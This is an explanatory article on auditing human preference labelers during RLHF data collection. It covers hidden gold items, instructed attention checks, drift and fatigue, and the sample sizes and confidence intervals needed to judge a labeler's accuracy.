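# Ongoing audits of preference labelers: hidden gold items, spot checks and drift detection

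## Why labelers are checked throughout a campaign

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them first on large amounts of text and then on people's judgments of their answers. The usual method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error against a reward that an engineer has defined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as replacing the engineer's definition with human feedback. This is useful because most people can pick which of two answers to a question about grief they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

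Labelers are paid to give their preferences. A campaign may employ forty labelers or several thousand, over weeks or months, and their work is recorded mostly as clicks. A click made after careful reading looks exactly like one made without it. Auditors try to tell the two apart during the campaign, while there is still time to act.

### How a campaign runs

In each comparison, a labeler reads a prompt (a request to the model) and two or more answers, then picks the best answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labeling campaign behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The prompts came mainly from customers who had tried an earlier version of the model. For each prompt, the labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 choices between two answers, so four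 answers yield 6 choices and nine yield 36. About 40 contractors did the labeling, and the training data for this stage covered about 33,000 prompts.

Other developers have asked labelers to do less in each task. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, reports that Anthropic's labelers in 2022 chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Labelers for Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2, wrote a prompt, chose one of two answers and marked how strongly they preferred it. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

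The developer then trains a second model on the choices. This reward model gives every answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a labeler will prefer the first, and if the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the policy, which is the language model itself, to write answers that score highly. The improved policy can then write new answers for labelers to compare, and the developer uses those comparisons to train a new reward model and a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that these steps can repeat indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from models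 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The steps are repeated, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because a policy may, after training, write answers unlike those on which the reward model learned to score.

Bad labels carry the same weight as good ones in training, but random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose careful labelers would prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten. If a fifth of all labels are coin tosses, A's recorded share falls to 82%. A still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5. Now suppose that fifth comes from labelers who always choose the longer answer. On pairs where careful labelers split evenly, the longer answer wins 60% of the time. The reward model will score length as a merit, though careful labelers did not, and the policy will learn to write longer answers. More data would average out the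 coin tosses but reinforce the preference for length.

### What agreement can show

The simplest way to look for bad labels is to compare one person's answers with another's. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two parties give the same answer, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by guessing. Two people who pick at random, with every option equally likely, agree 50% of the time when there are two options and 25% when there are four. Agreement is higher when both guessers favor the same option. Two labelers who each click the left-hand of two answers 80% of the time, without reading, will agree on 68% of items.

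Labelers in the InstructGPT campaign agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, two people would reach about that rate by always agreeing on 45% of the pairs and tossing coins for the rest. Ouyang and colleagues compare this with an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, in which the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. A labeler who differs from a colleague on a quarter of the items is therefore doing about as well as the people who run such projects.

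Some of that quarter is not error. *Users as Annotators* (2025) acknowledges that preference data often has no correct labels. Readers differ in how much detail they want, and a cautious reply that is welcome in a safety-critical setting may be irritating in casual talk. The spread of answers that a population of labelers gives to the same comparison, called its label distribution, can be wide. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people, representative of five countries, choose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers were hand-picked to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices differed substantially within every country.

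A labeler who departs from the expected answer may have clicked without reading, misunderstood the instructions, or understood everything and preferred a different answer. The recorded click is the same in each case. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add the labeler who has no view on the matter and produces one because the task demands it. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. When they dropped the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing labelers changes what the reward model learns, whether or not they were careless.

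How far a disagreement counts as a mistake also depends on what the labeler was told to do. Ouyang and colleagues gave detailed instructions and asked labelers to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, which a labeler can get wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who later collected their own preference dataset, told labelers to go by personal opinion alone and ignore what the company might value. Under that rule, labelers can do little wrong except fail to read or answer dishonestly, so checking their answers against one a researcher fixed in advance can test only for those failures. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says every campaign must decide whether labelers should be removed for giving too many unexpected answers. It finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such decisions, or none.

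### Error, fatigue, shortcuts and drift

Labels go bad, or change, in ways that call for different remedies.

Random errors are slips with no pattern. For example, a labeler reads two answers about boiling eggs at altitude, correctly decides that the left one is better, and accidentally clicks the one on the right.

Fatigue is a decline in care that comes from prolonged work and may reverse with rest. For example, a labeler in the sixth hour of a shift might read only the first paragraph of each answer and miss an arithmetic mistake in the last line of a tax calculation, which she would have caught in the next morning's batch.

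A shortcut is a simple rule or outside aid that a labeler uses instead of reading and judging the answers. For example, one labeler notices that the longer answer is usually the approved one and starts picking by length. Another pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict. Labelers can take these shortcuts even when they aren't tired, and rest won't stop them.

Drift is a lasting change in the criteria that a labeler, or the whole pool, applies. For example, a labeler might spend her first week marking down any answer that tells a user with a headache to see a doctor. By her tenth week, after reading hundreds of cautious answers, she prefers them. She read attentively in both weeks, so an attention check would not detect the change.

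A hiring test can give some idea of how often a candidate makes mistakes, but it cannot reveal fatigue, corner-cutting or drift, because they have not happened yet. The candidate is fresh, knows that someone is watching, and has not done the task long enough to learn what she can get away with or for her standards to shift. The task will also change. Ouyang and colleagues at first had labelers judge whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The answers change too, since each round may draw them from a newer policy. If the newer answers are closer to one another in quality, agreement will fall even though no labeler has become worse, and an auditor who watches only the agreement rate could mistake this for fatigue or drift.

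The InstructGPT figures give a small reason not to rely on the entrance test. The main group of labelers had passed a screening for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful output. A second group, from the same vendors but unscreened, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Screening may still have been useful, since its purpose was not to produce agreement, but the figures show that a pool's agreement rate is a poor guide to whether its members passed a test.

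Four kinds of check can go on while the work continues:

- A gold item is a comparison with an answer fixed in advance, mixed unmarked into the ordinary work.
- A shared item is an ordinary comparison that several labelers receive, so that researchers can compare their answers.
- A hidden repeat is a comparison that the same labeler meets again later, without notice.
- A spot check is a researcher's own review or relabeling of a sample of one labeler's work.

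Researchers also use two narrower checks, instructed checks and anchor comparisons. An instructed check tells the labeler which option to pick, so it tests only whether she read the item. An anchor comparison is a fixed type of comparison that researchers include in every batch so they can notice when labelers start answering it differently. Gold items work only for comparisons that have a right answer. Hidden repeats also work for comparisons without one, because they rely only on a labeler mostly agreeing with herself.

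### What developers disclose

Model developers published their most detailed accounts of managing labelers between 2019 and 2023, beginning with OpenAI's early work on text style and summaries. They have disclosed little since, according to Chalkidis, who used public documents to answer ten questions about six model families from five companies (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades.

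In a survey that runs to GPT-5, Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI after InstructGPT on how it hires, selects and prepares labelers. The documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention data-work platforms that engage and manage the workers. He found nothing for Gemma or Qwen. The comparatively open Llama 2 report describes a multi-step assessment of labelers, but those tests were for people who wrote example answers, and Chalkidis could not establish whether the people who compared answers also took them. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), he found that developers almost entirely stopped reporting on labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022.

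None of the survey's ten questions covers checks during the work. The closest ones cover preparation beforehand and data filtering afterwards, so the survey supports a conclusion about audits only indirectly. Developers who no longer mention hiring labelers are unlikely to describe their gold items. This silence doesn't prove that the checks have stopped. Chalkidis says it may also reflect trade secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new capabilities, a lack of anything new to report, or the growing use of model-generated data in place of human labels. Developers who were open about their methods in the early years did not always check labelers strictly, either. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had not filtered labelers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

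*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the indicators and the list of companies also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. The index covers where new human-made data came from, what instructions its makers received, and how the company paid and protected them, but it has no indicator for how anyone checked their work.

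Academic practice gives little reason to assume that labelers are routinely checked when a paper reports no checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers that used people to evaluate long machine-written texts. Only 6% reported filtering out low-quality data, for instance with attention checks, and 22% reported any procedure to ensure label quality. Some studies are more careful. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which studied how well models comment on fiction, the researchers checked each labeler's agreement rate, median time per story and variation in that time after every batch. They graded the outliers' work by hand, discarded the labels of those who failed, and had other people redo about 360 responses. However, those labels were used for evaluation rather than to train a model.

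The fullest recent account of checks in a preference campaign comes from a dataset that Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built in 2025. The account may exist because the dataset is for open research. The 3,603 labelers, from five countries, chose among four answers at a time. Everyone began with a training phase of ten tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in that phase were attention tests, a crude form of gold item. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one answer would be an essay, while the others concerned a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A person clicking at random would pass one test in four. Labelers who failed two or more tests were removed, and no group of 500 could move on to the main work until it had passed 85% of its tests.

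In the main phase, the checks relied on written reasons, which labelers had to give for 28% of their choices. Auditors rated samples of these reasons, and the team removed people for repeated low-quality reasons, for copying and pasting, and for suspected use of AI tools. (Both labeling vendors for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another open dataset, also took measures to keep language models out of the work.) Over the whole project, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 labelers who had failed several checks. A written reason is harder to fake than a click, and checking reasons does not penalize labelers for unusual preferences they can explain. But each of the two waves of collection lasted less than four weeks, and the median labeler made 67 comparisons, so even this account offers little evidence about how a labeler's standards change over months.

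## Making hidden gold items and keeping them hidden

A gold item is useful only if nearly all careful labelers would give the same answer and they cannot tell the item from ordinary work. It is hard to meet both conditions because comparisons with an obvious answer tend to look unusual. An item that blends in today may also stand out a month later, when the policy writes differently. The people running the checks must choose candidates, settle on the correct answers, mix the items into the queue, score the replies and retire the items before they stand out.

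### Choosing candidates

Suppose a user who is bitter about a breakup asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One answer advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, while the other recommends posting hurtful comments. A labeler told to choose the safer answer has little room for opinion. But if a user asks about the history of the bed, and both answers run from ancient sleeping platforms to adjustable beds, careful labelers could prefer either one.

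Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, used the breakup question as a gold item and gave the bed question as an example of a comparison with no certain answer. One of their models shows why the difference matters. A labeler judges carefully on a share θ of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. If p is the share of careful labelers who prefer answer A, this labeler's chance of choosing A is

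P(A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2 = 1/2 + θ(p − 1/2)

The further p is from 1/2, the better an item is at separating careful labelers from guessers. On the bed question, p is about 1/2, so θ drops out of the formula, and even the most careful labeler has the same chance of matching the expected answer as someone clicking at random. On the breakup question, p is close to 1, and the chance of passing ranges from 50% for a pure guesser to almost 100% for someone who always pays attention.

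Liu and colleagues set two criteria for gold items. The first is certainty. The second is that gold items should have the same format as the ordinary comparisons and come from the same range of prompts and answers. Otherwise a labeler may behave differently on them, and her score on them will not reflect the rest of her work.

### Fixing the answer

Researchers can label the candidate items themselves and keep those on which they agree. This ties the gold answers directly to what the researchers want, but it takes a lot of their time and eliminates many candidates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project in which labelers chose the best of four short texts. When two of the researchers did the same task, they picked the same text about 61% of the time, against 25% by chance. At that rate, requiring two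 researchers to agree would eliminate almost four in ten candidates.

A small group of trusted labelers is a cheaper source of gold items, but their answers reflect what they understood, which may not be what the researchers meant. In the OpenAI project, ordinary labelers judging summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 46% of the time but with a researcher only 38% of the time. This suggests that these labelers shared a criterion the researchers did not hold, though the margins of error (2 and 5 points) leave some doubt. If the trusted labelers share that criterion too, their gold items won't expose it.

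Software can also create gold items from ordinary work. According to Potato's *Quality Control Features*, a guide to an open-source labeling tool, the program can promote a comparison to gold once three labelers have given it the same answer. This is a weak test of certainty, because three careful labelers will agree 73% of the time on a pair where nine in ten prefer the same answer, but also 25% of the time on a pair where careful labelers are evenly split. If a queue held equal numbers of both kinds, about a quarter of the promoted items would be evenly split pairs. Requiring five labelers to agree would cut that to about a tenth. The program sensibly avoids scoring labelers on items that their own answers promoted and ignores answers from automated tools when deciding on promotion. Tools that draw on the same data can share the same mistakes.

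Researchers can make gold items without voting by damaging an answer on purpose. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favor their own answers when acting as judges, paired answers with the wrong prompts, reversed the word order within sentences, or deleted up to a third of the characters. Labelers in the final dataset gave these items the expected low ratings more than 97% of the time, but that figure excludes people the researchers had already removed for failing repeatedly. The off-topic answers that Zhang and colleagues used in their training phase are also items of this kind.

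Deliberately damaging one response makes the right answer certain, but a labeler who sees a paragraph written backwards knows at once that the item is a test. A subtler error, such as one changed temperature in a sound answer about cooking at altitude, would blend in better. The original would still be the better answer, but a labeler would have to read closely to see why.

Liu and colleagues propose using a reward model, which can screen a whole queue in hours. Its scores for the two answers in a comparison yield a probability P that people would prefer the first. The certainty score is

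c = |P − 1/2|

A comparison with P = 0.5 has a certainty of 0, and one with P = 0.98 or P = 0.02 has a certainty of 0.48. The researchers rank the comparisons by certainty and take as many from the top as they need. The candidates come from the queue itself, so they already have the right format.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the reward model's certainty could be trusted by comparing its predictions with the recorded choices in six preference datasets. On the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about, the model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. The match rate fell as the researchers included less certain comparisons. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. One of the six datasets contains judgments by GPT-4, so a match there is weak evidence that the model agrees with people.

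Accuracy just above 90% is good for a reward model but too low for an answer key. If the model is right on 92 of 100 gold items, a labeler who answers all 100 correctly will appear to fail the other eight. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts review the candidates before anyone uses them. The reviewers should also look for patterns across the pool. A reward model that scores long answers too highly will be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and a labeler who always picks the longer answer would pass a pool made from those pairs.

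### Gold items against instructed checks

An instructed check tells the labeler which answer to give, so nobody has to find an item whose answer is certain. These checks are easy to make and still common. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, placed three in every bundle of 30 posts and excluded the labels of anyone who failed two. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which collected labels for German TikTok comments about immigrants, used about ten per 100 items in the entrance test, five in the pilot and three in the main round.

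Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They gave 90 people nine comparisons each from a dataset about safety and asked them to choose the answer less likely to harm or offend. Two of the nine were checks. For 45 people, the checks were real gold items, for which a reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select. All participants knew that there was a check and that a bonus depended on it. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

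| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold separated the better labelers from the worse ones more clearly, but the advantage is only about four points. One mistake in seven comparisons lowers a labeler's score by 14 points, so the advantage is less than a third of one answer per person. With 45 people in each group, a few careless labelers could have created or erased it.

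The instructed version was also flawed because the researchers chose the required answer at random, and on the breakup question they required the harmful one. A labeler who followed the main instruction to pick the safer answer would have failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that real gold items also influence behavior more strongly, but comparing people who passed with people who failed cannot show that, because both results may simply reflect how careful each person was.

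The seven ordinary comparisons were fairly easy, too, because the researchers kept only those for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. They needed clear answers to measure accuracy, but this means the experiment offers no evidence on how well either check predicts a labeler's judgment of close pairs.

The result is still plausible, because a real gold item requires the same judgment as ordinary work, while an instructed check only requires reading. One labeler in the TikTok study passed the instructed checks but barely agreed with the other labelers about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded her because her average kappa was 0.13, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The six labelers they kept all scored 100% on the checks in the main round, so the researchers could not use the checks to tell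 them apart.

Instructed checks also raise false alarms. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of moral and factual reasoning, one such check in a personality questionnaire flagged 41 responses. Thirty-three were blank, apparently because a setting that should have forced an answer failed. The other eight people had picked a wrong option, but all had written relevant, substantial answers elsewhere in the study, and the researchers kept them.

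A very high failure rate can be hard to interpret. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of labelers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. They concluded that long texts requiring subjective judgment do not suit crowdsourcing. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the check, so passing does not prove that a person read the text.

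### Easy items and close pairs

Choosing gold items for their certainty means choosing easy ones, and a labeler can pass easy items while judging close pairs badly. Another model in Liu and colleagues' paper helps to show how badly. In this model, a careless labeler doesn't toss coins. She skims, so she notices large differences between answers and often misses small ones:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r_A − r_B))

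Here r_A and r_B are the scores an ideal reward model would give the two answers. A labeler with θ = 1 is fully careful, and one with θ = 0 is guessing. The table below compares a skimmer with θ = 1/2 to a labeler who judges carefully half the time and tosses a coin the other half.

| Lead of the better answer | Careful labeler picks it | Skimmer picks it | Half-time coin-tosser picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
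| 1 point | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2.2 points | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| 9.2 points | 99.99% | 99% | 75% |

The items in the bottom row are about as certain as the real gold items in the Prolific experiment. With such items, an auditor would quickly catch the coin-tosser but almost never the skimmer, although the two are equally poor on close pairs. Under this formula, the skimmer is easiest to distinguish from a careful labeler when the better answer leads by about 2.2 points. But careful labelers also miss one item in ten at that level, so an auditor cannot treat a single miss as a failure.

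Real labelers won't follow the formula exactly, but the OpenAI project shows a similar gap between passing checks and judging well. Its ordinary labelers had to perform well on items that several trusted labelers agreed about, which were probably the easier ones. On a broader sample of comparisons, they agreed with a researcher 38% of the time for summaries and 44% for story continuations, while researchers agreed with each other 61% and 62% of the time. Easy gold items may not fully explain the gap, since the labelers may also have been applying different criteria.

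A pool can include items of several difficulties, as long as the auditor scores the harder ones against the accuracy that careful labelers achieve rather than against 100%. Each harder item provides less information, so the auditor needs more of them, and the next section shows how many.

### Mixing items into the queue

In 2019, the data-labeling company Scale AI ran a system for the OpenAI project that is an early documented example of hidden gold in preference work. Scale first used OpenAI's written description to teach the task to a few trusted labelers. They labeled a large set of texts from the original language model, which had not yet been trained on preferences, and Scale kept the comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark items into the queues of freelance labelers.

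The system kept a running estimate of how reliably each freelancer labeled the benchmark items. The chance that her next item would be a benchmark depended on factors such as the system's confidence that she could label a certain category correctly. Varying the rate lets an auditor check more often where there is most doubt and avoids a regular pattern that labelers could notice. Scale removed freelancers who did poorly and sometimes compared freelancers' work with a small number of labels from the researchers.

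At first, a freelancer could not have told a benchmark item from a real one, because the same model had written both. They became distinguishable as the trained policies began to copy from their sources. By the end of training, the policy that summarized Reddit posts copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and the one that summarized news articles did so 98% of the time. The benchmark items came from the original model, which wrote more freely and was often wrong. When the researchers checked 30 of its summaries of Reddit posts, they found only six accurate, compared with 26 for the trained policy. Ziegler and colleagues mention that freelancers could have recognized the benchmark items, but don't report that any took advantage of this.

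Simpler systems insert gold items at a fixed rate. Potato's sample settings insert one after every 20 ordinary items, though the tool can also insert instructed checks at random with a set probability. Researchers should also place the correct answer on the left and right equally often, because if it is usually on the left, a labeler who habitually clicks left will pass.

Where to place gold items in a session depends on what the auditor wants to learn. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice doctored images, used three badly corrupted images and three instructed checks, all in the first three-quarters of the session so that tired participants would not fail them. This is fair when the aim is to exclude people who never paid attention. An auditor looking for fatigue should instead place some gold items late in the shift.

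Labelers can be told that the queue contains gold items, as long as they don't know which ones. The SCOOTER researchers told participants beforehand that there would be attention checks and what would happen if they failed.

### Scoring the replies

A choice between answers is easy to score because it either matches the gold answer or doesn't, but ratings are harder to score. An earlier version of the OpenAI project asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10, and Ziegler and colleagues found that two good labelers could use the scale quite differently, so there was no single correct number to compare them with. When most scores clustered around 7 and 8, labelers could also pass the filter without much thought.

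Potato can fail any reply to an instructed check that arrives too quickly, for example in under three seconds, whatever the labeler chose. By default, it shows the results of gold items to researchers on a dashboard but not to the labeler, who would otherwise learn which items were gold.

The dashboard also shows how often labelers miss each item, which helps to catch faulty gold. If one labeler misses an item, she may have been careless, but if most of the pool's best labelers miss it, the answer key is probably wrong. The researchers should then withdraw the item and correct the affected scores.

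Auditors need to score the gold items before the labels are used. In the OpenAI project, labels went to the reward model almost as soon as they were produced. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, some of her labels could already have affected training, and the researchers often noticed falls in quality only after a training run had finished. They planned to collect labels in batches in future, which would let an auditor score the gold items in each batch before releasing its labels.

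The checks also cost money, because the team pays labelers to answer gold items but does not train on those answers. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short project, finding good labelers this way can take more human work than producing the training labels. In their longer runs, the extra cost was modest.

### Rotating and retiring items

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that labelers can come to recognize gold items when researchers reuse a small pool. A larger pool reduces this risk. Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and about a hundred gold items, which is enough for a short job but not for a long campaign. If a labeler judges 200 comparisons a day and one in 20 is gold, she will see 100 gold items in ten working days. The pool would need 500 to avoid repeats over ten weeks.

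Researchers can produce that many gold items without writing each one by hand. The reward-model method yields more candidates with every new batch. Liu and colleagues also cite Oleson and colleagues (2011), who generated new gold items by altering existing labeled data and had people check by hand which alterations to use.

No labeler should see the same gold item twice, and each item should leave the gold pool after a set period, or sooner if labelers' results suggest that its answer is wrong or has become known. Retired items can still serve as worked examples for new recruits.

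Even a large pool goes stale when the policy changes, as Scale's did, so researchers need to draw new gold items from the current policy's answers whenever a new version enters the queue. This gets harder as the policy improves, because if its answers become closer in quality, fewer pairs will have a clear winner. The reward model may also be less reliable on the new answers because it was trained on an older policy's, which makes expert review of its choices more important. New items also differ somewhat in difficulty from the ones they replace, so a drop in a labeler's score after a rotation may be due to the items.

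Automatic promotion has a similar problem. Potato adds promoted items to the pool as work proceeds, so which ones a labeler sees depends partly on when she joined. Potato therefore reports her score on the researchers' original gold items separately, because those come from the same set for every labeler.

### Gold that teaches

Hettiachchi and colleagues give up secrecy to teach labelers. With visible gold, a labeler learns after submitting an item that it was a check and sees the correct answer beside her own, so she can do better next time. She can also object if the gold answer is wrong, which she cannot do if she never learns it was a test.

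The researchers tried this on a task with definite answers, drawing boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, which contained between one and 14 faces each. They scored how closely each box overlapped the correct one, from 0 for a missed face to 100 for a perfect match. The average score was 73.7 without visible gold items and 75.5 when about one task in five was a visible gold item.

Putting all the visible gold at the start gave the same average quality, but quality then declined as labelers completed more tasks. It stayed steady when the gold items continued. The researchers also tried placing gold often at first and less often later, at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, settling at one in 20. This schedule kept quality just as steady with 11 gold items in the first 100 tasks, compared with 20 for the regular schedule.

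Their best version reached 79.3. It showed labelers their running accuracy at the top of the screen, immediately gave another gold item to anyone who failed one, paid bonuses for good work and blocked people who kept failing. The researchers introduced these features together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Many labelers in the visible-gold groups left after a few tasks. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that the checks had deterred some people, but part of the improvement may have come from who stayed rather than from what they learned.

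Visible gold is harder to justify for preferences. A face has a correct outline, and the researchers had excluded cartoons and statues to keep it that way. If a labeler compares two replies to a grieving user and is told she chose wrongly, she may learn only what the researchers like. A later section considers how this affects the range of judgments. Visible gold is easier to justify when the answer follows from the written instructions, for example that a summary must not contain facts missing from the original. A campaign can use items like that openly in training and keep its other gold hidden once the real work begins.

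## How many gold items it takes to judge one labeler

Suppose a labeler gets 17 of 20 gold items right. Her score is 85%, but with a different 20 items she might have got 14 or 19 right. An auditor wants to know her true accuracy, the share she would get right over an endless supply of similar items, and 20 answers can only narrow that to a range.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. If s is the score, n is the number of gold items and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval runs between

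(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A labeler who gets 17 of 20 gold items right has a 95% Wilson interval of about 64% to 95%, so they may be missing anywhere from one item in twenty to about one in three. The simpler formula s ± z√(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score, n is the number of items and z is 1.96, puts the upper end just above 100% here, so the Wilson interval is better for short tests.

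The table shows how the range narrows for a labeler who keeps scoring 85%, if one item in 20 is gold and she judges 200 comparisons a day.

| Gold items | Correct | 95% interval | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% | 2 |
| 40 | 34 | 71% to 93% | 4 |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% | 10 |
| 400 | 340 | 81% to 88% | 40 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many gold items, and many labelers don't stay long enough to answer that many. In Zhang and colleagues' campaign, the median labeler made 67 comparisons. If one in 20 were gold, that would include about three gold items. Getting all three right gives an interval of 44% to 100%, so even a perfect score would not rule out guessing.

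### Telling 85% from 70%

An auditor usually needs to know only whether a labeler is accurate enough, not exactly how accurate they are. Suppose 85% is acceptable on a given set of gold items and 70% is not. The auditor sets a pass mark and flags anyone who scores below it. By chance, a good labeler may fail or a poor one may pass.

Common choices are to accept a 5% chance of flagging the good labeler and to ask for an 80% chance of catching the poor one. Under the normal approximation, which treats the scores as following a bell curve, the number of gold items needed is

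n = [(1.645√(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84√(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70)]² ≈ 42

The 1.645 comes from the 5% target for flagging good labelers, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% target for flagging poor ones. In practice the auditor would flag anyone who misses 11 or more of the 42 gold items. By exact binomial probabilities, that rule flags 4% of good labelers and 76% of poor ones, which is close to the targets.

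If 5% of items are gold, a labeler has to complete about 840 labels to reach 42 gold items, which takes a little over four days at 200 labels a day. By then the poor labeler has made about 800 ordinary comparisons, which may already be in the training data. Smaller differences take much longer to find, and telling 85% from 80% needs about 340 gold items, or nearly seven weeks of work at the same rate.

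Pass marks in real projects seldom come from a calculation like this. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) compared three research projects that paid people to label relations between things named in a text. One used 20% gold and removed labelers who scored below 80%, another used 30% gold with a cutoff of 85%, and the last used 13% gold with a cutoff of 67%. None of the research teams explained how they chose their numbers. The labeling company CrowdFlower defaulted to 20% gold and an 80% cutoff, and gave little advice on when to change them.

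Removal can also be automatic. Appen, another labeling company, says in its guide *Test Question Best Practices* that its platform tests people before and throughout a job, and stops giving work to anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold the customer sets. If the threshold is 80% and the platform applies it after 20 gold items, about 17% of labelers whose true accuracy is 85% will fail, and almost a quarter of those whose true accuracy is 70% will pass.

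### Good labelers who fail by chance

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to every labeler at every test. If an auditor tests 40 good labelers each week, about two will fail in an average week. Over ten weeks, each good labeler has a 40% chance of failing at least once, so about 16 of the 40 would. If the auditor removed people after one failed test, the pool would steadily lose good labelers.

False flags may also outnumber real ones. Suppose two of the 40 labelers are at 70% and the other 38 are at 85%. The weekly test will flag on average 1.6 of the poor labelers and 1.9 of the good ones, so a flagged labeler is slightly more likely to be good than poor. This happens because poor labelers are rare.

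One way to reduce false flags is to set a stricter pass mark. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 40 good labelers produce a false flag about once every two and a half weeks, but the test then needs about 66 gold items to keep an 80% chance of catching a poor labeler. Another way is to give everyone who fails a second set of 42 items and flag only those who fail both. False flags then drop from two a week to one every ten weeks, but the chance of catching a poor labeler in any one round also drops, from 80% to 64%. Tests that accumulate evidence from week to week make better use of the same answers, and a later section describes them.

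All these figures assume that a labeler's accuracy doesn't change in response to the test. But Liu and colleagues, who ran the Prolific experiment on gold items, argue that a labeler paid for passing will reduce her effort until she is just above the pass mark, where scores are least able to distinguish between labelers.

### From a score to a level of effort

A gold score depends on the items as well as the labeler. To separate the two, the auditor can use the effort model from the choice of gold items, in which a labeler who judges properly on a share θ of the items and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 1/2 + θ(p − 1/2). Turned round, the formula gives an estimate of θ from a score s:

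θ = (s − 1/2) / (p − 1/2)

If careful labelers get 95% of the gold items right, a score of 17 out of 20 suggests that this labeler judged properly about 78% of the time. The Wilson interval for her score is 64% to 95%, which puts θ, the share of items she judges properly, between about 31% and 99%.

With a different set of 20 items, a labeler who judges every item properly could also score 17. Suppose ten of the items have p = 0.95 and the other ten have p = 0.75. That labeler can expect to get 9.5 of the first ten and 7.5 of the rest right, for a total of 17. An auditor who mixes easy and hard gold items therefore needs at least a rough estimate of p for each item, for example from how often trusted labelers give the gold answer. If the auditor believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.90, a careful labeler will seem to guess on one item in nine.

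The model also shows how much less a hard item reveals about effort than an easy one. The information that one item gives about θ, in the statistical sense in which twice the information is worth twice as many items, is

(p − 1/2)² / (a(1 − a))

where a is the labeler's expected accuracy on that item. For p = 0.95 the gap p − 1/2 is 0.45, and for p = 0.65 it is 0.15, a third as large. Squaring that gives a ninth. For someone who guesses nearly all the time, a is close to 1/2 on both items, and a p = 0.65 item carries almost exactly a ninth of the information of a p = 0.95 item. For someone who judges half the items properly it carries about an eleventh, and for a fully careful labeler about a forty-third, because a careful labeler's rare misses on easy items are so telling.

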